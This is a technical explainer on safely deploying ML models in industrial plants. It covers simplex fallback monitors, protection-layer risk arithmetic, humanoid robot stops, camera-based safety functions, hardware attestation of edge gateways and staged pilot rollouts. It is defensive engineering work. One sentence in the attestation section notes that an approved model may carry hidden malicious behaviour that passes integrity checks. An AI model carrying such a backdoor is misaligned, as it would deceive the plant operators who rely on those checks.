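After a handover, the monitor should wait until the caramel has cooled well below 169 °C before it returns control. Otherwise the two controllers might keep alternating. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a similar gap between its switching thresholds. A small neural network normally controls a motor that balances a rod upright. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor combines the angles and speeds of the rod and its supporting arm into an instability score. It hands control to a simple controller if the score reaches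 1 and returns it to the network only when the score falls below 0.1. It also checks whether the network's latest output has arrived. After a strong push, the network was making the rod less stable, so the monitor switched to the simple controller, which restored the rod's balance.

The network had 4 milliseconds to produce each output. In 10,000 samples, the slowest output took 3.976 milliseconds, which leaves almost no margin. Late outputs seem likely over longer use, though the monitor is designed to catch them.

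One bad command could push the rod beyond recovery between checks, so a stronger guarantee would require the monitor to predict the next state. Nesti and colleagues left prediction out because of limited time and computing power. They report that the problem never occurred in their tests and that their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. Both controllers ran on one chip, with software keeping them apart, so a failure of the chip or its power supply could disable both. A separate logic unit, like the one used for the tank's 95 °C trip, avoids that.

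### Does an interlock make the model harmless?

Suppose the cooker also has an interlock that fails on 1% of demands. With a conventional controller, the cooker needs the interlock once every ten years, so there are 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 hazardous events a year, or one every 1,000 years. A model that raises demands to one a year increases this to 0.01 hazardous events a year, or one every 100 years.

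To restore the original risk, engineers would have to bring the demand rate back down or improve the interlock until it fails on only one demand in 1,000. Layer of protection analysis is a standard method for assessing such risks in process plants. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that engineers combine the frequency of an initiating event with the failure probabilities of the protection layers, then compare the result with a tolerable frequency to see how much more risk reduction the plant needs. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) counts failures of the ordinary control system among the initiating events, and a model's dangerous errors belong there too. If a plant adds a model without updating this analysis, the analysis still uses the old controller's demand rate.

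Assuming a low demand rate on a protection system also means assuming that the model rarely causes dangerous failures. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out that if a protection system is to face no more than one demand a year, the equipment and its control system together must not fail dangerously more than once a year, or about once in 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes about 30,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure.

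A good model can also make the plant safer. If steadier control reduced demands to one every 50 years, hazardous events would fall to 0.0002 a year. The plant can check for a reduction by logging every trip and comparing the rate before and after installation, although at such low rates it would need data from many similar cookers or many years.

Multiplying demand rate by failure probability assumes that the cause of a demand doesn't also disable the interlock. Suppose the model causes one demand a year, and 10% of these demands arise because the temperature probe reads too low. If the interlock uses the same probe, it misses all of those as well as 1% of the rest:

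0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 hazardous events a year.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter may repeat a planner's failure if both use the same corrupted camera images. In the design by Flehmig and colleagues, the hydrogen forecast and the emergency shutdown use the same sensors, so a sensor that reads too low could both make the forecast too optimistic and delay the shutdown.

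Separate probes help, but the plant must also decide how many must read high before the interlock acts. If one is enough, the interlock may cause more nuisance trips, which stop the process when nothing is wrong. Suppose each probe misses 1% of real overheating events and has a 0.1% chance of giving a false high reading on any day. If the faults are independent, the options compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Real overheating missed | Chance of a nuisance trip per day |
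|---|---|---|
| One probe | 1% | 0.1% |
| Two probes, either can trip | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Two probes, both must agree | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Three probes, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

Three probes with two-out-of-three voting do well on both measures, which is why this arrangement is common in process plants. Nuisance trips matter for safety as well as production, because operators who no longer trust an interlock may bypass it. A model can also cause unnecessary handovers by running too close to the limit. If it targets 168 °C, an ordinary two-degree fluctuation takes the caramel past the handover temperature.

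### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power makes a simple conveyor safe, but at the syrup tank it would also stop the pump, and syrup near the hot coil could overheat. The safer response is to shut off the steam and keep the pump running. A glass furnace has to stay hot because glass that solidifies inside can damage it. In continuous processes like these, the fallback may have to run for hours, with its own power supply, sensors and controller.

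A humanoid robot that loses power in mid-step falls over within seconds, whereas machinery standards generally assume that a machine without power comes to a harmless standstill. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. A humanoid's safe state is standing still, which requires working motors, sensors and balancing software.

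Researchers at Siemens built a test cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1 humanoid robot moves small cubes. Conveyors enclose most of the cell, and a light curtain covers the open side. If someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety PLC sends a wireless halt command to a software PLC on the robot, which passes it to the balancing software. Losing the wireless connection also triggers a halt. The robot can't move again until an operator resets the system.

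| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety PLC completes its cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a timeout of up to 192 ms |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced stop | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, but that total uses the 39-millisecond message time. With the full 192 milliseconds before the timeout, it comes to about 1.27 seconds. The relevant standard assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so someone could cover 1.8 metres in the first case and 2 metres in the second. Both distances exceed the cell's shorter side, even before engineers allow for the robot walking towards the person. The light curtain might therefore have to stand well outside the cell.

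The researchers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a stable standing position in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. That is encouraging, but with only 12 trials, the true fall rate for such stops could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The researchers have yet to measure nuisance stops, lost wireless messages and stopping distance at different speeds.

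An abrupt stop can make a humanoid robot fall, so stopping faster isn't always safer. A robot with one foot in the air usually has to finish its step before stopping. The balancing software could also fail while the robot is standing still.

For comparison, the study cites a conventional Siemens emergency stop that cuts power with two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) and has a calculated dangerous failure rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The humanoid relies instead on balancing software, which has no established failure rate, so Ding and colleagues don't claim certification for the complete robot. Their certified light curtain and safety PLC can make the stop command reliable but can't keep the robot upright. A plant could avoid much of the problem with a fence whose gate unlocks only after the robot has sat down or docked with a support.

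### Learned perception inside the safety function

Many engineers would keep AI out of safety functions. Foster calls keeping it out of certified control loops the most effective architectural guardrail. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the software part of IEC 61508 doesn't recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make it harder to show that software is correct, predictable and testable. ISO/IEC notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

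The best argument for including AI is that conventional sensors detect little. A light curtain stops a robot whether a person or a cardboard box breaks its beams, and it may not detect someone already past them. A camera model might distinguish a person from a box and keep track of the person.

General Monitors (2006) reports that its flame detector, which contains a neural network, received approval for hazardous environments in 2006. The company's brochure for a related model, *Multi-Spectrum Infrared Flame Detector*, describes that model as certified to IEC 61508 and suitable for SIL 3. The network distinguishes flames from most sources of false alarms, which is a much narrower task than finding people in a busy workshop. These detectors therefore show that some learned functions can be certified, but provide little evidence about whether camera systems can be.

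*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a camera model inside the safety function. Each of two identical low-cost computers detects people near a robot and checks the other computer for faults. A person inside the stop zone triggers a controlled stop, and one farther away makes the robot slow down.

During design, a language model turned the machinery standard ISO 13849 into a rule for the minimum distance between a person and the robot. The rule multiplies the maximum relative speed by the response time and adds a margin of 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. This seems a reasonable use of a language model because an engineer can check the formula before anyone relies on it.

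In tests over 10,000 cycles, the average response time was 35 to 40 milliseconds and the longest was 58 milliseconds. The researchers call the longest times worst-case execution times, but they are only the longest observed. At these speeds, 10,000 cycles take less than seven minutes, which is too short to rule out slowdowns from heat. The researchers also created four kinds of fault and measured how quickly the system detected them.

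| Fault | Detection time |
|---|---|
| AI accelerator stops responding | 2 ms |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms |
| Other computer's status signal disappears | 52 ms |
| Sensor fails | 2,010 ms |

The system deliberately delays reporting sensor faults to avoid false alarms. If one camera fails, the other computer should still protect people. But if glare or dust affects both cameras, someone could walk 3.2 metres before the system reports a fault. Restarting a computer after a serious fault takes about 40 seconds, during which the robot depends on the other computer alone.

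The system is designed to meet Category 3 and performance level d under ISO 13849. Broadly, Category 3 means that a single fault must not disable the safety function, and level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The tests are evidence that the system responds quickly and detects some hardware faults, but they don't show that it complies with the standard, because the paper gives neither a dangerous failure rate nor the share of people the model misses.

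That second figure matters more than the response time. A person walks only about 9 centimetres in 58 milliseconds, but if the model misses them, the robot doesn't stop. Suppose each computer misses one approaching person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million approaches. But if they run the same model with a similar view, they may both miss someone crouching behind a pallet, and the combined rate could stay near one in 1,000. With ten approaches an hour, that would be one dangerous failure every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the rate allowed for level d.

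Duplicate hardware doesn't solve this problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that conventional computational redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. TR 5469 recommends diversity, such as in sensors, hardware, training data and development teams, but Huang and colleagues use two deliberately symmetric computers.

Their experiments with recognising unusual objects and behaviour are further from practical use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average scores were 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and one set of objects scored 0.45. These models ran on a workstation rather than on the robot's computers, and the researchers present them only as a feasibility study.

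The paper's conclusion describes the results fairly, offering "a practical implementation path" and disclaiming full certification, although the full title calls the architecture "ISO-compliant". Until there is better evidence on how often the camera misses people, it is more useful for slowing the robot early, while a certified laser scanner or light curtain handles the final stop. If the camera misses someone, the robot approaches faster than it should, but the scanner can still stop it, provided engineers set the scanner's distances for the robot's full speed.

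## What hardware attestation proves and what it does not

The safety case for the syrup tank covers version 7 of the model, with specific settings, on one type of gateway. If the gateway is running something else, such as version 6 after a failed update or a file that an intruder has altered, the safety case no longer applies. Hardware attestation lets another computer check what the gateway has loaded. The gateway sends it a report of the loaded software and model files, signed with a key protected by a chip.

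### Secure boot, measured boot, encryption and attestation

People often confuse attestation with three related protections, most of which depend on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a file or message and that nobody has altered it since.

With secure boot, a device runs only code that has a valid signature. *Secure Boot Feature* (Schweizer, 2023) describes how this works on a Siemens controller. Code built into the processor checks the signature of the first program before starting it. That program checks the operating system, which checks the read-only part of the disk that holds the applications. If any check fails, the controller reboots.

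Measured boot records a hash of each component as it loads, but doesn't stop anything from running. Encryption keeps files unreadable to someone who steals the storage card. The table shows what each protection does if the gateway still holds version 6 of the model, which the company properly signed last year.

| Protection | Purpose | Effect on the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Refuses code without a valid signature | Loads it, unless it also checks version numbers |
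| Measured boot | Records a hash of each component that loads | Records it and carries on |
| Encryption | Keeps files unreadable without the key | Decrypts it as usual |
| Attestation | Proves the record to another computer | Reports it, so the other computer can reject it |

Secure boot works without a network connection, but if it stops a gateway from starting, the people who manage the gateway remotely can't reach it. Measured boot lets the gateway start, so they can still reach it. LF Edge, the group behind the open-source edge operating system EVE, concludes that EVE needs both.

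Encryption can also depend on the boot record. According to ZEDEDA's *Overview of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in EVE-OS*, a device running EVE normally releases its disk key only if the latest measurements match those from when it stored the key. If the security chip lacks suitable registers, the device stores the key without that condition. An encrypted disk therefore doesn't prove that the device started with approved software.

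### From power-on to a decision

Many gateways contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds secret keys and a set of registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into the registers that record the boot. It can only extend them, an operation that *A Practical Guide to TPM 2.0* covers in detail:

new = H(old || measurement).

Here H is the hash function, the measurement is the hash of a component, and || means that the chip joins the two values end to end. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. An attestation then goes as follows:

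1. The root of trust, a piece of code that nobody can alter in normal use, hashes the next program and extends a register before starting it.
2. Each program does the same for the one after it, up to the software that runs the model and the model's own files.
3. The computer that wants the report sends the gateway a random number it has never used before.
4. The TPM signs the register values together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
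5. The gateway sends back the signed values and a log of the individual measurements.
6. The other computer checks the signature and the random number, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares each measurement with a list of approved ones, called reference values.
7. It passes its verdict to whatever has to act on it.

The random number stops an intruder from replaying an earlier good report. A malicious program can't remove itself from the record, because the previous program measured it before it ran. It would have to find a measurement that turns the current register value into the approved one, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with a modern hash function.

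*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines standard names for the participants. The gateway is the attester, the computer that checks the report is the verifier, and the device that acts on the verdict is the relying party. At the tank, the relying party is the PLC, which accepts the model's setpoints only while the latest verdict on the gateway is good. The RFC lists a very similar use, in which equipment in hazardous chemical processing accepts commands only from devices that have passed attestation. Many older PLCs can't check a digital signature, so a supervisory computer might check the verdict and set a "model permitted" flag in the PLC.

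The verifier has to trust the chip's maker, which vouches for the TPM's key, and the software vendors, which supply many of the reference values, as tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods* (2019) explains. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the TPM also relies on another component to send it measurements, so a compromised component early in the chain could send it false ones.

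Small controllers often have no room or budget for a TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme from the industry body that specifies the TPM, needs much less hardware. Each chip contains a secret that no other chip has. At power-on, the chip calculates

program secret = H(device secret || hash of the first program),

then locks the device secret until the next restart and hands the result to the first program. That program derives a signing key from its secret, measures the next program and signs a certificate containing the measurement. If someone alters the first program, the chip calculates a different secret, which leads to a different key, and the verifier no longer recognises the signature. The same thing happens after a legitimate update to the first program, so the plant or the manufacturer then has to register the controller's new key. Later programs are easier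 to update because the first program can certify them with its existing key.

### Which files to measure

Measured boot doesn't necessarily cover the model. In ZEDEDA's *Remote Attestation Overview*, the firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader can measure the Linux kernel, and a Linux feature can measure programs and drivers. A model's weights are data rather than a program, so engineers need to check that the configuration includes them. For an edge model, the record should cover:

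- the weights and the structure of the network
- preprocessing files, such as scaling factors, units and the order of the inputs
- thresholds and output limits
- the inference software, its libraries, and the accelerator's driver and settings
- the firmware, the operating system and the power mode

Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, recommend an approved manifest for each device that covers much the same items and names the permitted versions. They also warn that measuring the main processor reveals nothing about an attached accelerator. The SPDM protocol lets the components inside one device authenticate each other, but Sethmann, Fraune and colleagues (2026) judged its specifications too immature when they chose their design for *EMILIE*, a German research project on edge devices for industrial plants.

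The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends keeping bills of materials for software and, where possible, for models, listing the origin and version of each component. Such a list is a natural starting point for reference values, but it alone doesn't show what a device has loaded.

Scaling files are easy to overlook. Suppose version 7 of the tank's model needs the temperature T scaled as (T − 70)/10, while version 6 used (T − 80)/10. An interrupted update installs the new weights but leaves the old scaling file. At 72 °C, the model should receive 0.2 but receives −0.8, which corresponds to 62 °C in version 7. The model then outputs a higher syrup setpoint, which the PLC holds at its upper limit of 74 °C.

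A toy hash shows how attestation would detect this. Each extension multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. Unlike a real hash, this one is easy to work backwards, but real attestation also computes each new register value from the old value and the new measurement.

| Component | Approved measurement | Approved register value | Gateway's measurement | Gateway's register value |
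|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 214 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Inference software | 605 | 103 | 605 | 103 |
| Weights | 387 | 108 | 387 | 108 |
| Scaling file | 142 | 898 | 650 | 406 |

If the measurements stop at the weights, the gateway reports the expected value, 108, and passes. If they also include the scaling file, the gateway reports 406 instead of 898 and fails, and the log shows which file caused the failure. Secure boot would not have helped, because the company had signed both files. Packing the weights, scaling factors and thresholds into a single signed file would make this mismatch much less likely.

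### What a matching report leaves open

A model that chooses bad setpoints for glucose syrup will pass every attestation if it is the model the company approved. A gateway whose temperature probe reads 0.8 °C too low will also pass. An officially released model may contain hidden malicious behaviour, and Oesch and colleagues note that such a model would pass checks on its origin. Engineers then have to rely on behavioural tests, which can't cover every input.

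Attestation also reveals little about what has happened since the measurement. The random number shows that the signature is new, but the measurements may date from the last restart. If the gateway started 200 days ago, today's report is a new signature on 200-day-old measurements. It won't reveal a weight that flipped in memory last month or one that an intruder altered yesterday. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between certifying what is installed, which attestation does, and guaranteeing what the device then computes, which it doesn't. Restarting the gateway during each weekly clean would keep the measurements less than about a week old, though an intruder could still alter the memory between restarts.

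The security chip (TPM) can itself have faults. CipherWatch's *CISA Advisory* (2026) reports a flaw in the TPM software of several Siemens industrial computers. An attacker with local access could use it to read sensitive data from the chip or stop the chip from working. The TPM's firmware therefore needs patches, and its version belongs on the approved list.

Despite these limits, attestation can make other evidence more reliable. The earlier example assumed that all 1,000 devices ran the same model while they collected 3 million failure-free hours in 125 days. Suppose 80 of them had the old scaling file. Their 240,000 hours are evidence about a different configuration, and without attestation the engineers might not notice. If they exclude those hours, the upper bound on the failure rate rises only slightly, from 1.0 to about 1.1 failures per million hours, and it applies to the files that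 the company wants to approve.

### Checks while the model is running

Runtime attestation tries to cover the time after a device starts. It can involve repeating the measurements, recording the path a program takes, or proving that a particular calculation took place. All of these use processor time that the control program may need to finish its scan on schedule.

In *AMORT-V1*, Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026) measured how frequent reports affect the timing of OpenPLC, an open-source PLC program, on a Raspberry Pi 5. They tested seven configurations for 30,000 cycles each, with a deadline of 10 milliseconds. No cycle missed its deadline, and the slowest took 0.317 milliseconds. Each test lasted only five minutes, so by the rule of three, up to one cycle in 10,000 could still be late, or 864 a day. The large margin makes that unlikely on this board, but many PLCs have far slower processors.

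The reports were quick partly because they used a small stored record of the software's state. The researchers also hashed the whole OpenPLC installation, 355 megabytes in 6,239 files. This took 392 milliseconds (39 control cycles) with the files already in memory and 8.35 seconds (835 cycles) with the files on storage.

The protocol also signs reports in batches. Each report carries a short code calculated with a shared key, and the computer that collects the reports signs each batch. With one signature and one saved log entry per report, the protocol took about 4.4 milliseconds per report. With batches of 4,096, this fell to 0.005 milliseconds. However, a missing report can go unnoticed until the next signature. One device that reports every second takes 68 minutes to fill a batch of 4,096, while 1,000 such devices take about four seconds.

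Das and colleagues exclude changes to memory after the measurement and assume that the measuring software is trustworthy. With their method, each report takes fewer resources, but reporting every second instead of once a day gives no better evidence of what is in memory if the reports use an old measurement.

To detect changed weights, the device has to hash the copy in memory the model is using, not the file on disk. At the speed measured for files already in memory, hashing 5 megabytes of weights would take about 5.5 milliseconds, more than half of a 10-millisecond cycle. The device could instead hash 100 kilobytes per cycle, which would take about 0.1 milliseconds and cover all the weights every half second.

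Large models may need to be checked by sampling a few layers at a time. *AttestLLM* (2025), which deals with language models on local devices, uses a protected timer to trigger these checks periodically. Suppose a model has 40 layers, someone has altered one of them, and each check covers two layers at random. A single check misses the change 95% of the time, but 60 checks all miss it only about 5% of the time. With one check a minute, the altered model would probably run for several minutes before detection, so sampling suits slow equipment, such as a syrup tank, better than fast equipment, such as a robot.

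Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its instructions, so that a verifier can spot a path the program should never take. The overhead depends on how many jumps the device has to log, according to *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026). Its test programs range from interpreters, which jump constantly, to numerical programs, which spend most of their time in simple loops. *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao, 2025) cut the data that microcontrollers send by an average factor of 52 on a set of benchmark programs. *RunPBA* (2025) uses security features in off-the-shelf processors, because many earlier methods needed custom hardware.

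Most neural networks resemble the numerical programs, so recording their jumps should add fairly little overhead. But for the same reason, control-flow attestation won't detect altered weights. An ordinary network runs nearly the same instructions whatever its weights are, so a corrupted model would produce a normal record.

Proof of execution comes closest to what a plant would want. In Kiri and colleagues' system, a protected part of a microcontroller checks the program and model, lets them read the sensor and calculate a result without interference, and signs the result. A small image classifier took 1,161.76 milliseconds in this system instead of 1,160.93, an increase of 0.07%. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds, which would be far too slow for a fast control loop but acceptable for a setpoint that changes every few minutes.

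A more serious obstacle for control is that the microcontroller can't respond to anything else for more than a second during the calculation. It has a single core, and the device turns off interrupts so that nothing can tamper with the calculation. The control loop would therefore have to run on another chip. The proof also starts at the sensor's electrical connection, so it can show that the model received a reading of 71.8 °C, but not that the syrup was at that temperature.

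### When a check fails

A failed check doesn't mean that the process is in danger. A mismatch shows that something differs from the approved list. The cause could be an attack, an interrupted update or an outdated reference value. A missing report may only mean a loose network cable. Repeating the request may retrieve the missing report, but a real mismatch will persist until someone changes the device or the list.

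The plant can stop the equipment, fall back to a conventional controller, or carry on with an alarm. The right choice depends on what the device controls. For the equipment in earlier examples, a reasonable policy might look like this:

| Device | No report | Report doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Cap inspection camera | Raise an alarm and continue for a set time | Send bottles to another inspection |
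| Tank's setpoint model | Raise an alarm and continue for a set time | Return to the fixed setpoint of 72 °C |
| Caramel cooker's control model | Hand over to the simple controller | Hand over to the simple controller |
| PLC that runs the tank | Raise an alarm and investigate | Keep the process under close watch and plan a shutdown |

The PLC is the hardest case because it has no simple replacement. If it reboots in the middle of a batch, nothing controls the steam valve until it restarts, and the plant depends on the separate 95 °C trip. Yet automatic reboots are a common response. The Siemens controller reboots after a failed signature check, and Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog that restarts a device if good attestation results stop arriving. Rebooting is reasonable before a process begins or on a gateway whose output is only advisory. A plant can therefore run its strictest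 check before each batch, when refusing to start does little harm, and use a milder response during the batch.

False failures matter too. A plant that checks 20 gateways once a minute makes 28,800 checks a day, so even if only one in 10,000 fails without good reason, it will have about three false failures a day. That would hardly matter if each one caused a return to a 72 °C setpoint, but if each one stopped a bottling line, someone would probably turn attestation off.

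Oesch and colleagues warn that isolating a healthy device, such as a drone or a heart monitor, can do as much harm as an attack. They add that an attacker who can trigger a protective shutdown may disable the device this way at a critical moment. An attacker gains much less if the protective response is to return to ordinary control.

### Sites that lose their connection

If the verifier is in a distant data centre, every network outage also interrupts attestation. *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, notes that a connection with 99.9% availability can be down for 8 hours and 46 minutes a year. It argues that attestation and logging should run locally, just as a PLC keeps controlling a process when the network fails.

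One solution is to put the verifier on site. In the EMILIE demonstrator, a computer acting as the control room collects the reports and displays the state of each device. The checks can then continue during an internet outage, although the local list of approved versions may become out of date.

The gateway can also carry proof of an earlier check. The verifier signs its verdict, and the gateway keeps it to show to relying parties, which Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model. Suppose each verdict is valid for 12 hours and the gateway renews it hourly. When the connection fails, the verdict has at least 11 hours left, which is enough even if the year's entire 8 hours and 46 minutes of downtime comes in a single outage. But if the company withdraws the model during the outage, the site may go on using it for almost 12 hours. A shorter validity period reduces that risk but causes more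 needless fallbacks.

Restarts are harder, because a power cut may also take down the network. Secure boot still works without a connection, and so does a disk key that the TPM releases only for approved measurements. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) describes extending this to the model, so that inference runs only if the hashes of the device's software and the model match the expected values. The device can enforce this rule offline. LF Edge expects EVE devices, including those on factory floors, to restart after a power cut and resume work on their last known configuration even if the connection is still down.

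A device can save its reports during an outage and send them later. In the tests by Das and colleagues, the collecting computer would need less than 9 milliseconds to process an hour of saved reports from a device that reports every second. Late reports help an investigation, but they arrive too late to stop the PLC from following a wrong setpoint during the outage.

Restoring a lost connection can itself be dangerous. NSPE describes a 2023 accident at an Australian coal mine where driverless trucks had lost contact with their central system. An excavator operator left his cab during the outage. As he was going to get back in, the connection returned, and a truck started up and reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. The article reports no attestation failure, but a plant that automatically restores a model's authority after successful attestation could create the same hazard. Automatic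 restoration is harmless at the syrup tank, but for equipment that people approach when it is stopped, an operator should first confirm that the area is clear.

### Reference values after an update

Every approved update changes at least one hash. If the company updates 20 bottling lines before it adds the new values to the verifier's list, all 20 will fail attestation even though the devices are working properly. The company therefore has to add the new values first and keep the old ones on the list until every line is updated. It then has to remove the old values, or a device that reverts to the old version will still pass.

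A TPM can prevent such a slip with a counter that only goes up. In the update process that Sethmann and colleagues built, a device accepts a software package only if its version number matches the counter. This stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known weakness, but it also stops the plant from returning to an earlier version. If version 8 causes problems, the company has to release version 7's files again under a new number. It makes sense to rehearse this before the first update, because the plant may need to do it in a hurry.

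Some files legitimately differ between devices. If each tank has its own probe correction, each gateway needs its own reference value for that file. Leaving the file out of the measurement would be simpler, but a wrong correction could then go undetected, like the wrong scaling file. Log files don't belong in the measurement because they change constantly.

Anyone who can edit the reference list can decide which models the plant accepts. A change to the list should therefore get the same review and sign-off as a change to the control program, and the person who built the model shouldn't be able to approve the change alone.

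### Older equipment and use so far

Many plants have equipment that can't take a security chip such as a TPM. The EMILIE team couldn't add one to its industrial camera during the project, so it used a software simulator instead. The simulator showed that the reporting software worked, but it provided no hardware protection, because someone who controls the camera's software could also control the simulator.

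A gateway can report on itself and collect reports from devices behind it, but it can't verify the software on a device that has no trustworthy way to measure itself. Hashing the program that an old PLC returns will catch honest mistakes, such as an outdated version, but a compromised PLC could return the approved program while running another. It is usually better to put the model on a newer gateway that supports attestation and leave the old PLC with its simple program, fixed limits and a locked cabinet. Sensor readings also need protection on the way to the gateway. CAN, a common wiring standard for sensors, has no encryption or authentication, so Sethmann and colleagues convert its signals to a protected connection as early as possible.

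Even where the hardware exists, manufacturers often make little use of it. Sethmann and colleagues surveyed 47 industrial gateways and computers and found that 27 had a TPM. The makers of only seven of these described using it for functions such as secure boot or encryption, and six of those seven offered no support for it in their applications. The survey probably dates from near the start of the project in 2022, so the numbers may have improved.

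Among commercial products, ZEDEDA offers remote attestation for edge devices and Siemens has documented secure boot for a controller platform, but attestation designed for industrial control is mostly at the prototype stage. *Enhancing Industrial Device Onboarding Using Remote Attestation* (Trykoz, Leander and colleagues, 2026), from Mälardalen University and the automation company ABB, presents a reference implementation that checks a new device before it joins a plant's network. The implementation uses OPC UA, a common industrial communication standard. EMILIE was about cement mills, but its security demonstrator used a model wind turbine and Raspberry Pi computers.

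There seems to be no public account of a plant that uses attestation to decide whether a model may change a setpoint. As a result, nobody outside the companies concerned can say how often healthy devices fail the check in daily operation, or how often operators override the result.

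## How a conservative pilot gives a model control in stages

Attestation can confirm that the syrup tank's gateway is running version 7 of the model, but the plant still has to decide how much control version 7 should have. In a conservative pilot, the model gains control in small steps that the plant can reverse. The pilot is limited in scope, for example to one tank and one product. Engineers decide in advance which results will move the model forward a stage, send it back or end the pilot.

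A typical sequence is shadow mode, advisory mode, closed loop within narrow limits, and then wider use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts tests on recorded data and in simulators before all of these, which is where a method such as DEPLOY-RL fits. It allows full use only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the rollback, meaning the return to the earlier arrangement. A plan for the tank might look like this:

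| Stage | Move forward after | Go back after |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 60 days with no late results and no values outside 70–74 °C, plus sensible output in ten simulated sensor faults | Any failure that the engineers can't explain |
| Advisory mode | 300 recommendations, with a known reason for each one that operators rejected | An accepted recommendation that spoils a batch |
| Closed loop, 71–73 °C | 90 days that include a cold delivery, a pump stop and a change of supplier | A trip caused by the model, or more than two returns to the fixed setpoint in a week |
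| Wider use | A clean month on each added tank or product | The same events on any tank |

The numbers are illustrative, but a plant should set its own before the pilot starts. If a poor model has a good week half the time, a team that can declare success after any good week will get one within four weeks 94% of the time.

*BALLAST* (2026) proposes numerical criteria for a security system that keeps changing a plant's configuration to hinder attackers. The system first observes for 14 days, and its prediction error must stay below 0.1 for seven days in a row. For the next 14 days, it makes changes at least four minutes apart, with twice the usual safety margin. A single violation returns the plant to a fixed configuration. The system passes after 5,000 changes without a violation.

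Those criteria are clear, but meeting them proves little. By the rule of three, 5,000 changes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate as high as one in about 1,700. The system can make 720 changes a day in full operation, so there could still be a violation every two or three days, before allowing for the smaller margin. The schedule is also tight, since 5,000 changes at four-minute intervals take 13.9 of the 14 days.

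### Shadow mode

Shadow mode tests the installed device on live data. It can reveal late results, missing inputs, wrong units and recommendations that make no sense to operators. *LC-Opt* (2025), which plans this stage for liquid cooling in data centres, describes it as a way to verify performance on real data without risk.

Shadow mode carries no risk because the model's output doesn't reach the plant, but for the same reason it never tests how the plant responds to the model's actions. Suppose a model that sets the steam valve directly makes every correction 2.5 times too strong. If the syrup is 1 degree too cool, the model's first move leaves it 1.5 degrees too warm, and the second leaves it 2.25 degrees too cool. After five moves it is 7.6 degrees too warm. In shadow mode, the conventional controller removes each deviation before it can grow. The log contains only proposed moves that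 are in the right direction but larger than the controller's, and engineers might mistake them for the improvement they wanted.

Replaying old data has the same limitation. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) tests a controller in "advisor mode" alongside a recorded production batch. The controller recommends an action at each step, but the next measurement always comes from the record, whatever the controller recommended. This is a fair test of single decisions on real data, but it can't show whether a whole sequence of them would have produced a good batch.

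A model that fails in shadow mode goes back to development. Engineers should look most closely at its output during disturbances, because a model can easily match the existing controller when the process is steady.

### Advisory mode

In advisory mode, operators carry out some of the model's recommendations, so the model starts to affect the plant. This stage also shows whether the recommendations make sense to operators and arrive in time to be useful.

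Operators decide which of the model's recommendations reach the process. If they accept 285 of 300 and all 285 turn out well, the results don't show how the other 15 would have turned out. In closed loop, the model would have carried out those 15 too. Engineers can run them through a simulator and ask the operators why they rejected them. A high acceptance rate is also weak evidence if operators have stopped checking the recommendations.

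An operator who enters a new value every 15 minutes also gives the syrup time to settle, while a model in closed loop might change the setpoint every minute. Advisory mode can therefore fail to reveal an oscillation that only appears with frequent changes.

### Closed loop within narrow limits

Closed loop is the only stage in which the model's actions continuously shape its own next inputs. This stage can reveal oscillation, extra wear on the valve and disturbances to other equipment, such as the pasteuriser on the same boiler. The PLC's limits and the fallback controller keep most mistakes small.

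Narrow limits can also hide a bad model. If the PLC allows 71 to 73 °C and the model outputs 80 °C all day, the syrup stays at 73 °C and the temperature record looks excellent. Engineers therefore need to log both the model's output and the value the PLC allowed. A model that spends much of its time at a limit should go back a stage, even if the product is good.

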